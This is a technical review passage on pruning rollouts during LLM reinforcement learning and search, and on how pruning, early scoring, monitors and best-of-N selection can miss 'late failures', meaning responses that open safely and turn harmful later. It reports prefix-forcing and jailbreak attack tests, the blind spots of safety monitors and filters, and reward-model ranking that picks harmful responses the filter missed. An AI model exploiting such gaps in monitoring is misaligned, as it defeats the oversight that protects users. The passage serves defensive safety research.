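Generating rollouts is expensive. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, cite measurements that put it at between about 70% and over 90% of the time for each training step. ARRoL, which Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) present in *Prune as You Generate*, cuts this cost by pruning rollouts partway through:

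1. The language model starts 16 rollouts for each problem.
2. When a rollout reaches 512 tokens, a small two-layer network called the quality head scores it from the model's internal state.
3. The system converts that score into an estimated probability of success, q, based on how often earlier rollouts with similar scores were right.
4. It uses q to set each rollout's chance of survival, then decides at random which ones to stop. On average, half survive.
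5. The survivors continue to the end, and a program checks their answers.
6. The system calculates advantages among the survivors only, and uses them to train the language model. The survivors' results also train the quality head.

ARRoL aims for survivors that are half right and half wrong, because this gives the greatest variation in reward. On a hard problem it should therefore cut weak rollouts, but on an easy one it should cut some strong ones. The published formula does something different:

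chance of survival = 0.5 + δ + 0.5 × (0.5 − q)

Here the adjustment δ keeps the average survival rate at one half, and the system also applies upper and lower limits. This formula always favours rollouts with a lower q, which would make the balance worse on hard problems. Yet when Qwen-3-4B was trained with ARRoL, an average of 40% of the rollouts in a group were correct, compared with 32% under random pruning. The code may use a different rule from the published one, or the ARRoL-trained model may have solved more problems because it had learned more.

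Across four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, training with ARRoL was 1.61 to 1.67 times as fast as ordinary GRPO. For the smallest Qwen model, generation time fell from 107 to 73 seconds and update time from 63 to 30 seconds. Generation speeds up less than updating because every rollout has to reach 512 tokens before the system can cut it.

Average accuracy rose by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points, but for Qwen-3-4B, nearly all of the gain came from three contests with 30 or 40 problems each. The model trained with pruning solved five more problems in total on these contests (counting a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts was right). On three larger sets of problems, average accuracy was 47.3% with or without pruning. The results support the claim that pruning saves a lot of time with little or no loss of accuracy, but they are weaker evidence that it makes models better at mathematics.

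### Three other ways to treat a stopped rollout

ARRoL leaves stopped rollouts out of training, whereas *ESPO* counts them as failures and gives them a reward of −1. To decide when to stop a rollout, ESPO measures how far the model's sampled tokens depart from its most likely ones, and compares this with a value function's forecast of the reward. It stops a rollout after fewer unusual tokens if the forecast is poor. Without the −1 penalty, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME contest fell from 46.3% to 43.7%, and stopping rollouts at random gave 42.4%.

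The penalty also applies to some good rollouts. ESPO wrongly stopped 2.7% of all rollouts, and training treated each of them as a failure. If it met its target of stopping 25%, about one in nine of the rollouts it stopped was a wrongful cut. ESPO also tends to miss confident errors, because a model that is confidently wrong chooses few unusual tokens. For the same reason, it might miss a late failure that moves smoothly from a warning to instructions.

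Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, go further and reward rollouts based on their predicted outcome. Their system, Precog-RM, compares an agent's actions so far with earlier successful and failed attempts at the same task. Once it is confident enough that the agent will succeed or fail, it stops the rollout and assigns the predicted reward. In a test on customer-service tasks with an 80% confidence threshold, about a quarter of these predictions were wrong.

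*Selective Rollout* (Zhai and Wang, 2026) stops whole groups of rollouts by agents doing simulated household tasks. It drops a group if all eight rollouts have taken almost the same first ten actions, on the assumption that they will earn the same reward.

| Method | What a stopped rollout contributes | Saving | Accuracy or success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARRoL, Xu and colleagues | Nothing | 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast | 2.3 to 3.0 points higher |
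| *ESPO*, 7-billion-parameter model | A reward of −1 | 22% fewer tokens | 73.2%, against 71.2% without pruning |
| Precog-RM, most cautious setting, Gill and colleagues | Its predicted reward | 10% less computation | 35.6%, against 35.0% |
| Precog-RM, most aggressive setting | Its predicted reward | 63% less computation | 28.3%, against 35.0% |
| Selective Rollout, Zhai and Wang | Nothing, and the whole group is dropped | 10.7% less time | 2.5 points higher |

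The cautious version of Precog-RM lets at least four of every 16 rollouts finish and receive their real reward. The aggressive version can stop any rollout, and it produced about half as much improvement as ordinary training.

The errors of Zhai and Wang's rule are the closest parallel to late failures. In a trial on 100 groups, the rule selected 21, of which 17 did end with equal rewards. In the other four, the rollouts began with the same drawer-by-drawer search, but some succeeded and others failed. Safety training might have a similar problem. If all the responses to a risky request began with the same words of refusal, the rule could drop the group before any of them turned harmful.

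### Cut rollouts have no known ending

Once a system cuts a rollout, nobody can tell whether it would have ended well. ESPO could measure wrongful cuts only by letting the model finish the cut rollouts and leaving the extra tokens out of training.

Pruning can also let mistakenly low scores persist, because ARRoL's quality head learns only from the rollouts that survive. If the head underrates safe responses with clumsy openings and the system cuts most of them, few will reach the end and provide evidence against the low score. ARRoL reduces this risk by giving every rollout some chance of survival.

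Leaving out rollouts can also stop a model from learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a training run in which every rollout that reached the length limit was left out. Many legitimate rollouts were long, so this removed most of the batch. Too few remained in each group to show any difference in reward, and the model stopped improving, though the training loss did not reveal the cause.

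Stopping rollouts because they are slow raises a related safety problem. *TAILROLL* (2026) stops the slowest rollouts once enough others in the group have finished, on the grounds that the rest may add little. But responses that turn harmful late will often be longer than plain refusals, so stopping long responses could leave the model with few such examples to learn from.

### Later text without a training signal

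Rewarding a rollout before it ends causes a separate problem. If Precog-RM predicts success after an agent's tenth action, training reinforces those ten actions, but the agent never takes the later ones, so it learns nothing about them. A safety version might similarly reward a response for a careful warning and end the rollout there. Training would make the warning more likely without affecting what the model tends to write next. Ordinary safety training already appears to change later tokens relatively little, and ending rollouts early would remove even that small effect.

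Some methods score complete responses but train only on their openings. *BPPO* (2026) updates the model on a fixed number of tokens from the start of each selected response. *Well Begun, Half Done* (2025) starts with short openings and lengthens them as training proceeds. The reward reflects the ending, but these methods can apply it to opening words that did not cause it.

Suppose a safe response and a late failure open with the same warning, and their advantages are +1 and −1. In ordinary GRPO, the effects of these advantages on the warning cancel. The later tokens differ, so training makes the safe continuation more likely and the harmful one less likely. If training used only the openings, the model would learn nothing from this pair. If the openings differed, it would learn to avoid the late failure's warning, although the warning wasn't the harmful part.

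*PS-PPO* (Hwang and Kim, 2026) corrects for this bias. It generates and scores every response in full, then picks a random cutoff for each and trains only on the text before it. A token with a 20% chance of being included counts five times as much when it is, so its average contribution is 0.2 × 5 = 1, the same as in full training. Later tokens therefore keep their average influence, though the updates become noisier. This correction can't work if training always stops at the same point, because the tokens after that point are never included.

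With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the method scored 85.0% on MATH-500, compared with 83.9% for full GRPO and 83.3% for training on only the first 512 tokens. Model updates took 33% to 45% less time than with several other methods, but generation took just as long.

### From checkable answers to safety

These pruning results come from tasks whose outcomes a program can check. Most are in mathematics, and the two agent studies used simulated tasks with clear success or failure. The stopping rule in *DUET* (2026), designed for code as well as mathematics, stops a long rollout that hasn't yet produced a recognisable answer, such as a completed block of code. A safe response has no equivalent marker, since it can become harmful in its next sentence.

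No published study appears to have tested safety training with pruned rollouts. *AlphaAlign* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to improve safety, with one reward for safety and another for helpfulness, but does not seem to use pruning. The survey by Gholipour and colleagues includes 86 works on making rollouts more efficient and focuses on reasoning by design.

Applying these results to safety is therefore an inference, and whether it holds depends largely on the final reward. A mathematics checker marks a wrong answer as wrong even if the first 90% of the solution was sound. Safety training may instead use a reward model, which can do well on benchmarks after learning mostly from the openings of responses. If the reward model doesn't penalise late harm, reinforcement learning could make late failures more common, much as fine-tuning on those failures would.

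If the final reward detects late harm, keeping responses with safe openings could be useful. Training on a group that contains both safe responses and responses that turn harmful later would teach the model which continuations to avoid after a safe start. The system would have to finish those responses and train on their later text.

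## Ways to prune that guard against late failures

Researchers have proposed several changes to early scoring that could reduce late failures, although they designed most of them for other purposes. The most relevant tests use scores of partial responses to search for safe responses, and their results conflict.

### Searching with partial safety scores

In *SAFFRON-1*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared search methods on Llama-3-8B. They forced each response to begin with ten tokens of a harmful answer, then let the model write up to 32 more. Llama Guard 3 1B, a small safety model, scored only finished responses for best-of-N, but also scored partial responses for beam search and for a tree search that explores several possible continuations before choosing one.

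The attack success rate is the proportion of requests that still get a harmful response. With about 90 trillion calculations (90 TFLOP), it was around 50% for best-of-N, 70% for beam search and 80% for tree search. This comparison used only about 33 requests, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but the methods came in the same order in two larger tests with equal computing budgets:

| Method | Attack success, Ai2 Refusals | Attack success, HEx-PHI |
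|---|---|---|
| No search | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Tree search | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-N | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| SAFFRON-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

Qiu and colleagues attribute beam search's weaker results to the computation that scoring requires. To choose among four possible next tokens, beam search has to run the scorer four times at every token, whereas best-of-N runs it once per response. Letting beam search consider four continuations instead of two lowered attack success from 78.1% to 56.2%, so partial scores did help, but it raised the computation from 122 to 320 TFLOP. The experiment doesn't rule out that partial scores are also poor predictors of how safe the full response will be, because beam search at 320 TFLOP still did slightly worse than best-of-N at 90.

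SAFFRON-1 reduces computation by using a scorer that rates every possible next token in a single run. Qiu and colleagues trained the scorer on 4 million scores that Llama Guard had given to partial responses. They also blocked tokens that never appeared in the training data, since the scorer's ratings of those would be arbitrary. SAFFRON-1 needed about 60 TFLOP to reduce attack success to around 40%, while the best alternative needed about 190.

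The new scorer imitates Llama Guard's ratings, so it probably has the same blind spots. The test also measures whether search can make a response safe after a harmful opening, which has little to do with late failures. A response that objected for 32 tokens, only about 24 words, and then returned to the instructions would count as safe.

Beam search did better in Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *STAIR*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to reason about a request's risks in steps before answering, then trained a scorer on partial reasoning. To get the training data, they grew a tree of continuations from each request, rated the final answers, and passed the ratings back to the earlier steps. Safety and helpfulness each ran from −1 to 1:

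reward = safety × helpfulness + 2 × safety

A safe answer always gets a positive reward, and an unsafe answer always gets a negative one. Helpfulness raises the reward of a safe answer but lowers that of an unsafe one, because harmful answers do more damage when they are more helpful.

On StrongReject, a test that includes harmful requests disguised to get past safety training, best-of-N and beam search each raised the model's safety score by about 0.06 on a 0-to-1 scale. Beam search raised it from 0.88 to 0.94. The scorer had learned from how continuations ended, which may explain why beam search did about as well as best-of-N. But Zhang and colleagues also scored whole reasoning steps instead of single tokens, and counted only the computation used to generate text, not to score it.

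The two studies are therefore compatible. Partial scores can guide a model towards safe answers, but the drawbacks of scoring at every token can outweigh the benefits. A pruning system that scores each response only two or three times avoids most of those drawbacks. Neither study reports how many of the remaining harmful responses had started safely.

### Expected, best and worst endings

An early score can estimate different things about how a response will end. STAIR's scorer learns roughly the average result of the continuations in its search tree. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, argue for the best possible ending instead. In their example, one opening leads equally often to final scores of 6 and −6, and another always leads to 4. The expected endings are 0 and 4, so a scorer based on them prefers the second opening. A scorer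 based on the best ending prefers the first, by 6 to 4. It learns this rule:

score of an opening = highest score among the opening plus each possible next token

They object to expected endings because these depend on the language model, which the system is trying to improve on. The objection makes sense for their method, in which the scorer influences every token and can steer the first opening towards the 6. Pruning doesn't steer the responses that survive; the language model continues them as usual, and a single continuation of the first opening scores 0 on average. If the system wrote several continuations and always chose the best, the average would be 3 with two continuations and 4.5 with three. The first opening is therefore the better choice only if the system can write at least three continuations of it.

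Scoring an opening by its best possible ending is nearly useless for safety. A model can stop and refuse at almost any point, so nearly every opening could still lead to a safe response. If safe endings score 1 and harmful ones score 0, an opening that turns harmful 90% of the time scores 1, the same as one that never does.

The opposite choice is to score an opening by its bad endings. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) uses conditional value-at-risk, the average result within a chosen worst fraction of cases, to train language models. A developer could also train an early scorer to estimate this measure. Suppose opening A leads to a final score of 8 in 95% of cases and −10 in the other 5%, while opening B always leads to 6.

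| What the early score estimates | Opening A | Opening B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ending | 8 | 6 | A |
| Expected ending | 7.1 | 6 | A |
| Average of the worst 5% of endings | −10 | 6 | B |

Only the last score gives the top rank to the opening that never fails. It also takes the most samples to learn, because bad endings may be rare. If 5% of continuations turn harmful, a developer needs to generate 59 continuations for a 95% chance of seeing a harmful one. Pruning by this score would also cut some openings that usually lead to excellent answers.

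Bad-case scoring helps when the final score mixes safety with helpfulness, because good typical answers can otherwise offset a small risk of serious harm. It adds nothing if the final score records only whether a response is safe, because the expected score is then the chance of a safe response, which already ranks openings by risk. The worst-5% average would be less useful than the expected score in that case, since an opening with a 6% chance of harm and one with a 90% chance would both get the lowest possible score.

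Another solution is to keep safety out of the main score altogether. In Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, each response starts with a safety budget, and harmful text uses it up:

remaining budget = starting budget − harm so far

Safe text never adds to the budget, so a long, careful opening doesn't offset later harm. Once the budget runs out, the system gives the response a very large penalty. Ji and colleagues prove that an ideal version would stay within its budget with a probability approaching one. With the practical version, 91% of Alpaca-7B's responses and 100% of Beaver-7B-v3's were safe.

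The proof covers only harm that the safety scorer detects. The full formula also allows a discount that makes later harm count less, which a developer worried about late failures should switch off. A response that fails late still has its whole budget when its safe opening ends, so the budget helps only if the system keeps checking after that point.

### Training the scorer on partial responses

Developers can also train a scorer on the kind of text it will judge. Xie and colleagues tested SP-PRM, their scorer for shortened responses, on harmful requests, adding "Sure here's" after each request to encourage compliance. The table shows attack success for Llama-3.2-1B.

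| Search method | Ordinary reward model | SP-PRM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.4% | |
| Beam search in blocks of tokens | 42.8% | 40.1% |
| Best-of-16 | 45.8% | 43.5% |
| Best-of-64 | 41.4% | 38.2% |

The new scorer, SP-PRM, lowered attack success by 1.4 to 3.2 percentage points across all the search methods and both models. Xie and colleagues describe a reduction of 20%. Attack success falls by 20 points between no search and best-of-64 with SP-PRM, but best-of-64 with the ordinary reward model already lowers it by 17 points.

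One training step may make the new scorer less useful against late failures. A second reward model also rates each pair of shortened responses, and the training leaves out any pair where it disagrees with the label for the full responses. Suppose a late failure with an elegant opening is paired with a safe response with a clumsy one. The label favours the safe response, but the second reward model is likely to favour the elegant opening, so the pair is left out until the shortened text is long enough to include the harm. The new scorer can learn to recognise harm once it starts, but it sees few examples of good openings that lead to bad endings.

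Xie and colleagues included this step because, without it, the scorer guided models towards repetitive and sometimes incoherent text. A developer could try keeping the discarded pairs only for risky requests, then check whether the writing gets worse.

A value function avoids the problem by learning from actual continuations, but generating them takes a lot of compute. Training one for safety on 10,000 openings, with 32 continuations of 500 tokens each, would require generating 160 million tokens and judging 320,000 responses. The developer would have to repeat much of this work after changing the language model, and the value function still couldn't distinguish a safe response from one that fails late if both had the same opening.

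Using the language model's own probabilities as the early score takes less compute, but this score needs the same kind of check. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) acknowledges that if these probabilities don't match the final reward, beam search may discard the best openings before the reward model scores them.

### Repairing a response instead of discarding it

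In principle, a system could keep the beginning of a late failure and replace the rest. Pu and colleagues do this for reasoning problems. Their method ranks the candidates by reward, keeps roughly the top half, discards the bottom 30% and repairs those in between:

1. The reward model scores the response at regular intervals.
2. The system finds the first interval over which the score falls.
3. It deletes everything after the start of that interval, and the language model writes a new ending with more randomness than before.
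4. The repaired response competes with the others again, and the system keeps it only if it now ranks high enough.

Pu and colleagues estimate the benefit with a simple formula:

gain = 1 + (share of middling responses × chance that a repair succeeds) ÷ share of good responses

In one mathematics test, 52.5% of responses were good and 14.8% were middling. Every repair succeeded, meaning that the reward model ranked the repaired response highly, not that its answer was correct. These figures give a gain of 1.28, so the method would need about 22% fewer samples than simply rejecting weak responses.

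The scoring interval also affects accuracy, which on a set of difficult science questions was 29.7% with intervals of 5 or 10 but 23.7% with 1 or 100. Very short intervals can trigger a repair after a meaningless dip in the score, while long ones let errors develop before the system detects them.

Nobody seems to have tested repair on late failures. Repair could work only if the reward model lowered its score when the harm began. If it scored the harmful ending highly, the response would rank near the top and never be sent for repair. If it scored the ending very low, the system would discard the response, which is wasteful but safe.

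The new ending might also turn harmful, because it starts from the same opening. If 5% of continuations turn harmful and the reward model detects all of them, one repair reduces the rate to 0.25%. If 69% turn harmful, as they did after Tian and colleagues' altered model refused requests in one group, about 48% would still be harmful after one repair. Recovery training, which teaches a model to abandon harmful text, could help by making a safe continuation more likely.

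Where the system cuts a response also matters. *From Judgment to Interference* gives the example of a response that warns poaching is illegal, then turns with the word "However" to people determined to do it anyway, and offers them a guide. If a repair deleted only the guide, the sentence introducing it would remain, and the model would probably write another guide. A safer repair would go back to a point before the "However".

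Pu and colleagues warn that rewriting gives a reward model's biases more influence than selection does, because the system keeps producing new text that fits those biases. They advise against using the method with a reward model that nobody has audited on the kind of requests it will handle.

### Reading every survivor to the end

A monitor that reads each response as the model writes it can catch harm that begins after the last pruning check. The monitor in *From Judgment to Interference* rates every token and stops a response once it has counted a set number of harmful ones. It is trained on labels for individual words and for the whole response, so it learns to judge unfinished text.

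This training greatly reduced false alarms. On unfinished text, a detector of the same size trained only on complete responses caught 98.4% of harmful responses but also stopped 37% of harmless ones. The specially trained monitor caught 97.2% of harmful responses and stopped only 2.3% of harmless ones.

Requiring more harmful tokens before stopping a response reduces false alarms but misses more harm. As the required number rose, the share of stopped responses that were harmful increased from about 84% to 98%, while the share of harmful responses that the monitor caught fell from about 99% to 91%. A pruning system can wait for more evidence because, unlike a streamed chat, it shows nothing until it has chosen a response.

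The 7-billion-parameter monitor took about as long per token as a language model of the same size. It can run alongside the language model with almost no delay, but this roughly doubles the computation. A 0.5-billion-parameter version took less than a quarter of the time and was only slightly less accurate. Monitoring only the responses that survive pruning would reduce the computation further.

The monitor's results don't show how well it catches late failures. It stopped about half of the harmful responses within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%, so most of them probably failed early. Its accuracy on responses that turn harmful near the end could be much lower than 97%.

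A simpler option is to let the surviving responses finish, remove any that a safety model rejects, and choose the one with the highest reward from the rest. This would catch many late failures, but choosing by reward can favour the failures that the safety model misses. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) tested this with 714 requests from harmful-behaviour and jailbreak tests, and 256 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Llama Guard filtered the responses, a reward model ranked those that passed, and a separate classifier judged whether the top-ranked response was harmful.

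| Reward model used for ranking | Harmful winners with 1 candidate | Harmful winners with 256 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% |
| Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% |

The filter and the responses were the same in both rows, so the difference comes entirely from the ranking. With 256 candidates, about 1.6% of requests had no safe response left to choose. In the other cases where a harmful response won, a safe response had passed the filter but scored lower.

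In a simulation by Wachi and colleagues, 39% of responses were safe and passed the filter, 1% were harmful and passed, and the filter correctly rejected the rest. The harmful ones that passed had lower true quality than the safe ones, but their rewards varied much more. Choosing the highest-reward response that passed gave a harmful result 2.3% of the time with one candidate and almost always with 8,192. Choosing at random among the responses that passed kept the harmful share near its starting level.

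Pruning can increase this risk by freeing compute to generate more candidates. Choosing at random among the responses that pass the filter would remove the extra risk, but it would lose most of the quality improvement that best-of-N is meant to provide. A better first step is to test the reward model on responses that have passed the filter, including late failures, before raising the number of candidates.

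### An audit of a pruning system

None of these safeguards shows a developer whether pruning favours late failures in a particular system. Because pruned responses have no endings to examine, an audit has to let a random share of them finish:

1. The system prunes as usual on a set of risky requests.
2. Whenever it condemns a response, it makes a random draw. One in five continues to the end, but can't win and doesn't affect later cuts.
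3. People, or a model other than the reward model, read each finished response in full and mark where any harm begins.
4. Each survivor counts once in the results, and each spared response counts five times, because it stands for itself and four that the system stopped.

Suppose the system starts 1,000 responses and cuts 500. Of the 500 survivors, 35 fail late, which is 7%. The audit lets 100 of the cut responses finish, and 3 of those fail late. Those 100 are a fifth of the cut responses, so an estimated 15 of all 500 would have failed late. Without pruning, the late-failure rate would have been about (35 + 15)/1,000, or 5%. Pruning therefore raised the rate among the remaining responses from about 5% to 7%.

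The audit must choose responses at random, because finishing only those that narrowly missed the cutoff would show nothing about the rest of the responses marked for pruning. The weights also make the estimate noisier, as one more late failure among the audited responses would raise it from 5% to 5.5%. Auditing a larger share reduces the noise but uses more tokens. If full responses had 1,000 tokens and were scored at token 250, pruning would use 625,000 tokens, and finishing one in five of the responses marked for pruning would add 75,000, or 12%.

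The same spared responses show how many good ones the system cuts, which the developer can compare with a budget for wrongful cuts.

So far the audit compares survivors with all the responses, but users see only the winners. The developer should also compare the winners from pruning with those from full best-of-N at equal compute. In the example, 625,000 tokens is enough for 625 full responses, so pruning should be compared with best-of-625, not best-of-1,000. The compute used for scoring should count too, since it made such a difference in the SAFFRON-1 tests. A third run that cuts the same number of responses at random would show how much of any effect comes from the early scores.

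This comparison needs many requests. Suppose that 5% of winners fail late with full best-of-N, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 7% with pruning. A standard formula gives the number of requests for each system:

number needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.93) ÷ (0.07 − 0.05)² ≈ 2,200

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The two products in brackets measure the random variation in each system's results. The developer would therefore need about 4,400 requests in total, with one winning response to each.

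Running both systems on the same requests can reduce the number of requests needed. If pruning changed the outcome for only 4% of requests, making 3% worse and 1% better, about 780 requests would be enough. Mistakes by the judge increase the number needed. If the judge caught 90% of late failures and wrongly flagged 2% of the other responses, the measured rates would be 6.4% and 8.2%, and the number needed for each system would rise from 2,200 to about 3,400. Generating more responses to the same few requests helps much less than adding requests, because those responses tend to succeed or fail together.

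Together, the two comparisons help locate the fault. If late failures are more common among survivors but not among winners, final scoring is removing the extra failures that pruning let through. If they are more common among winners too, the developer could delay the first look, cut fewer responses or retrain the early scorer. If full best-of-N produces just as many late failures as pruning does, changing the pruning is unlikely to help, and the developer should work on the final scorer or the language model instead.
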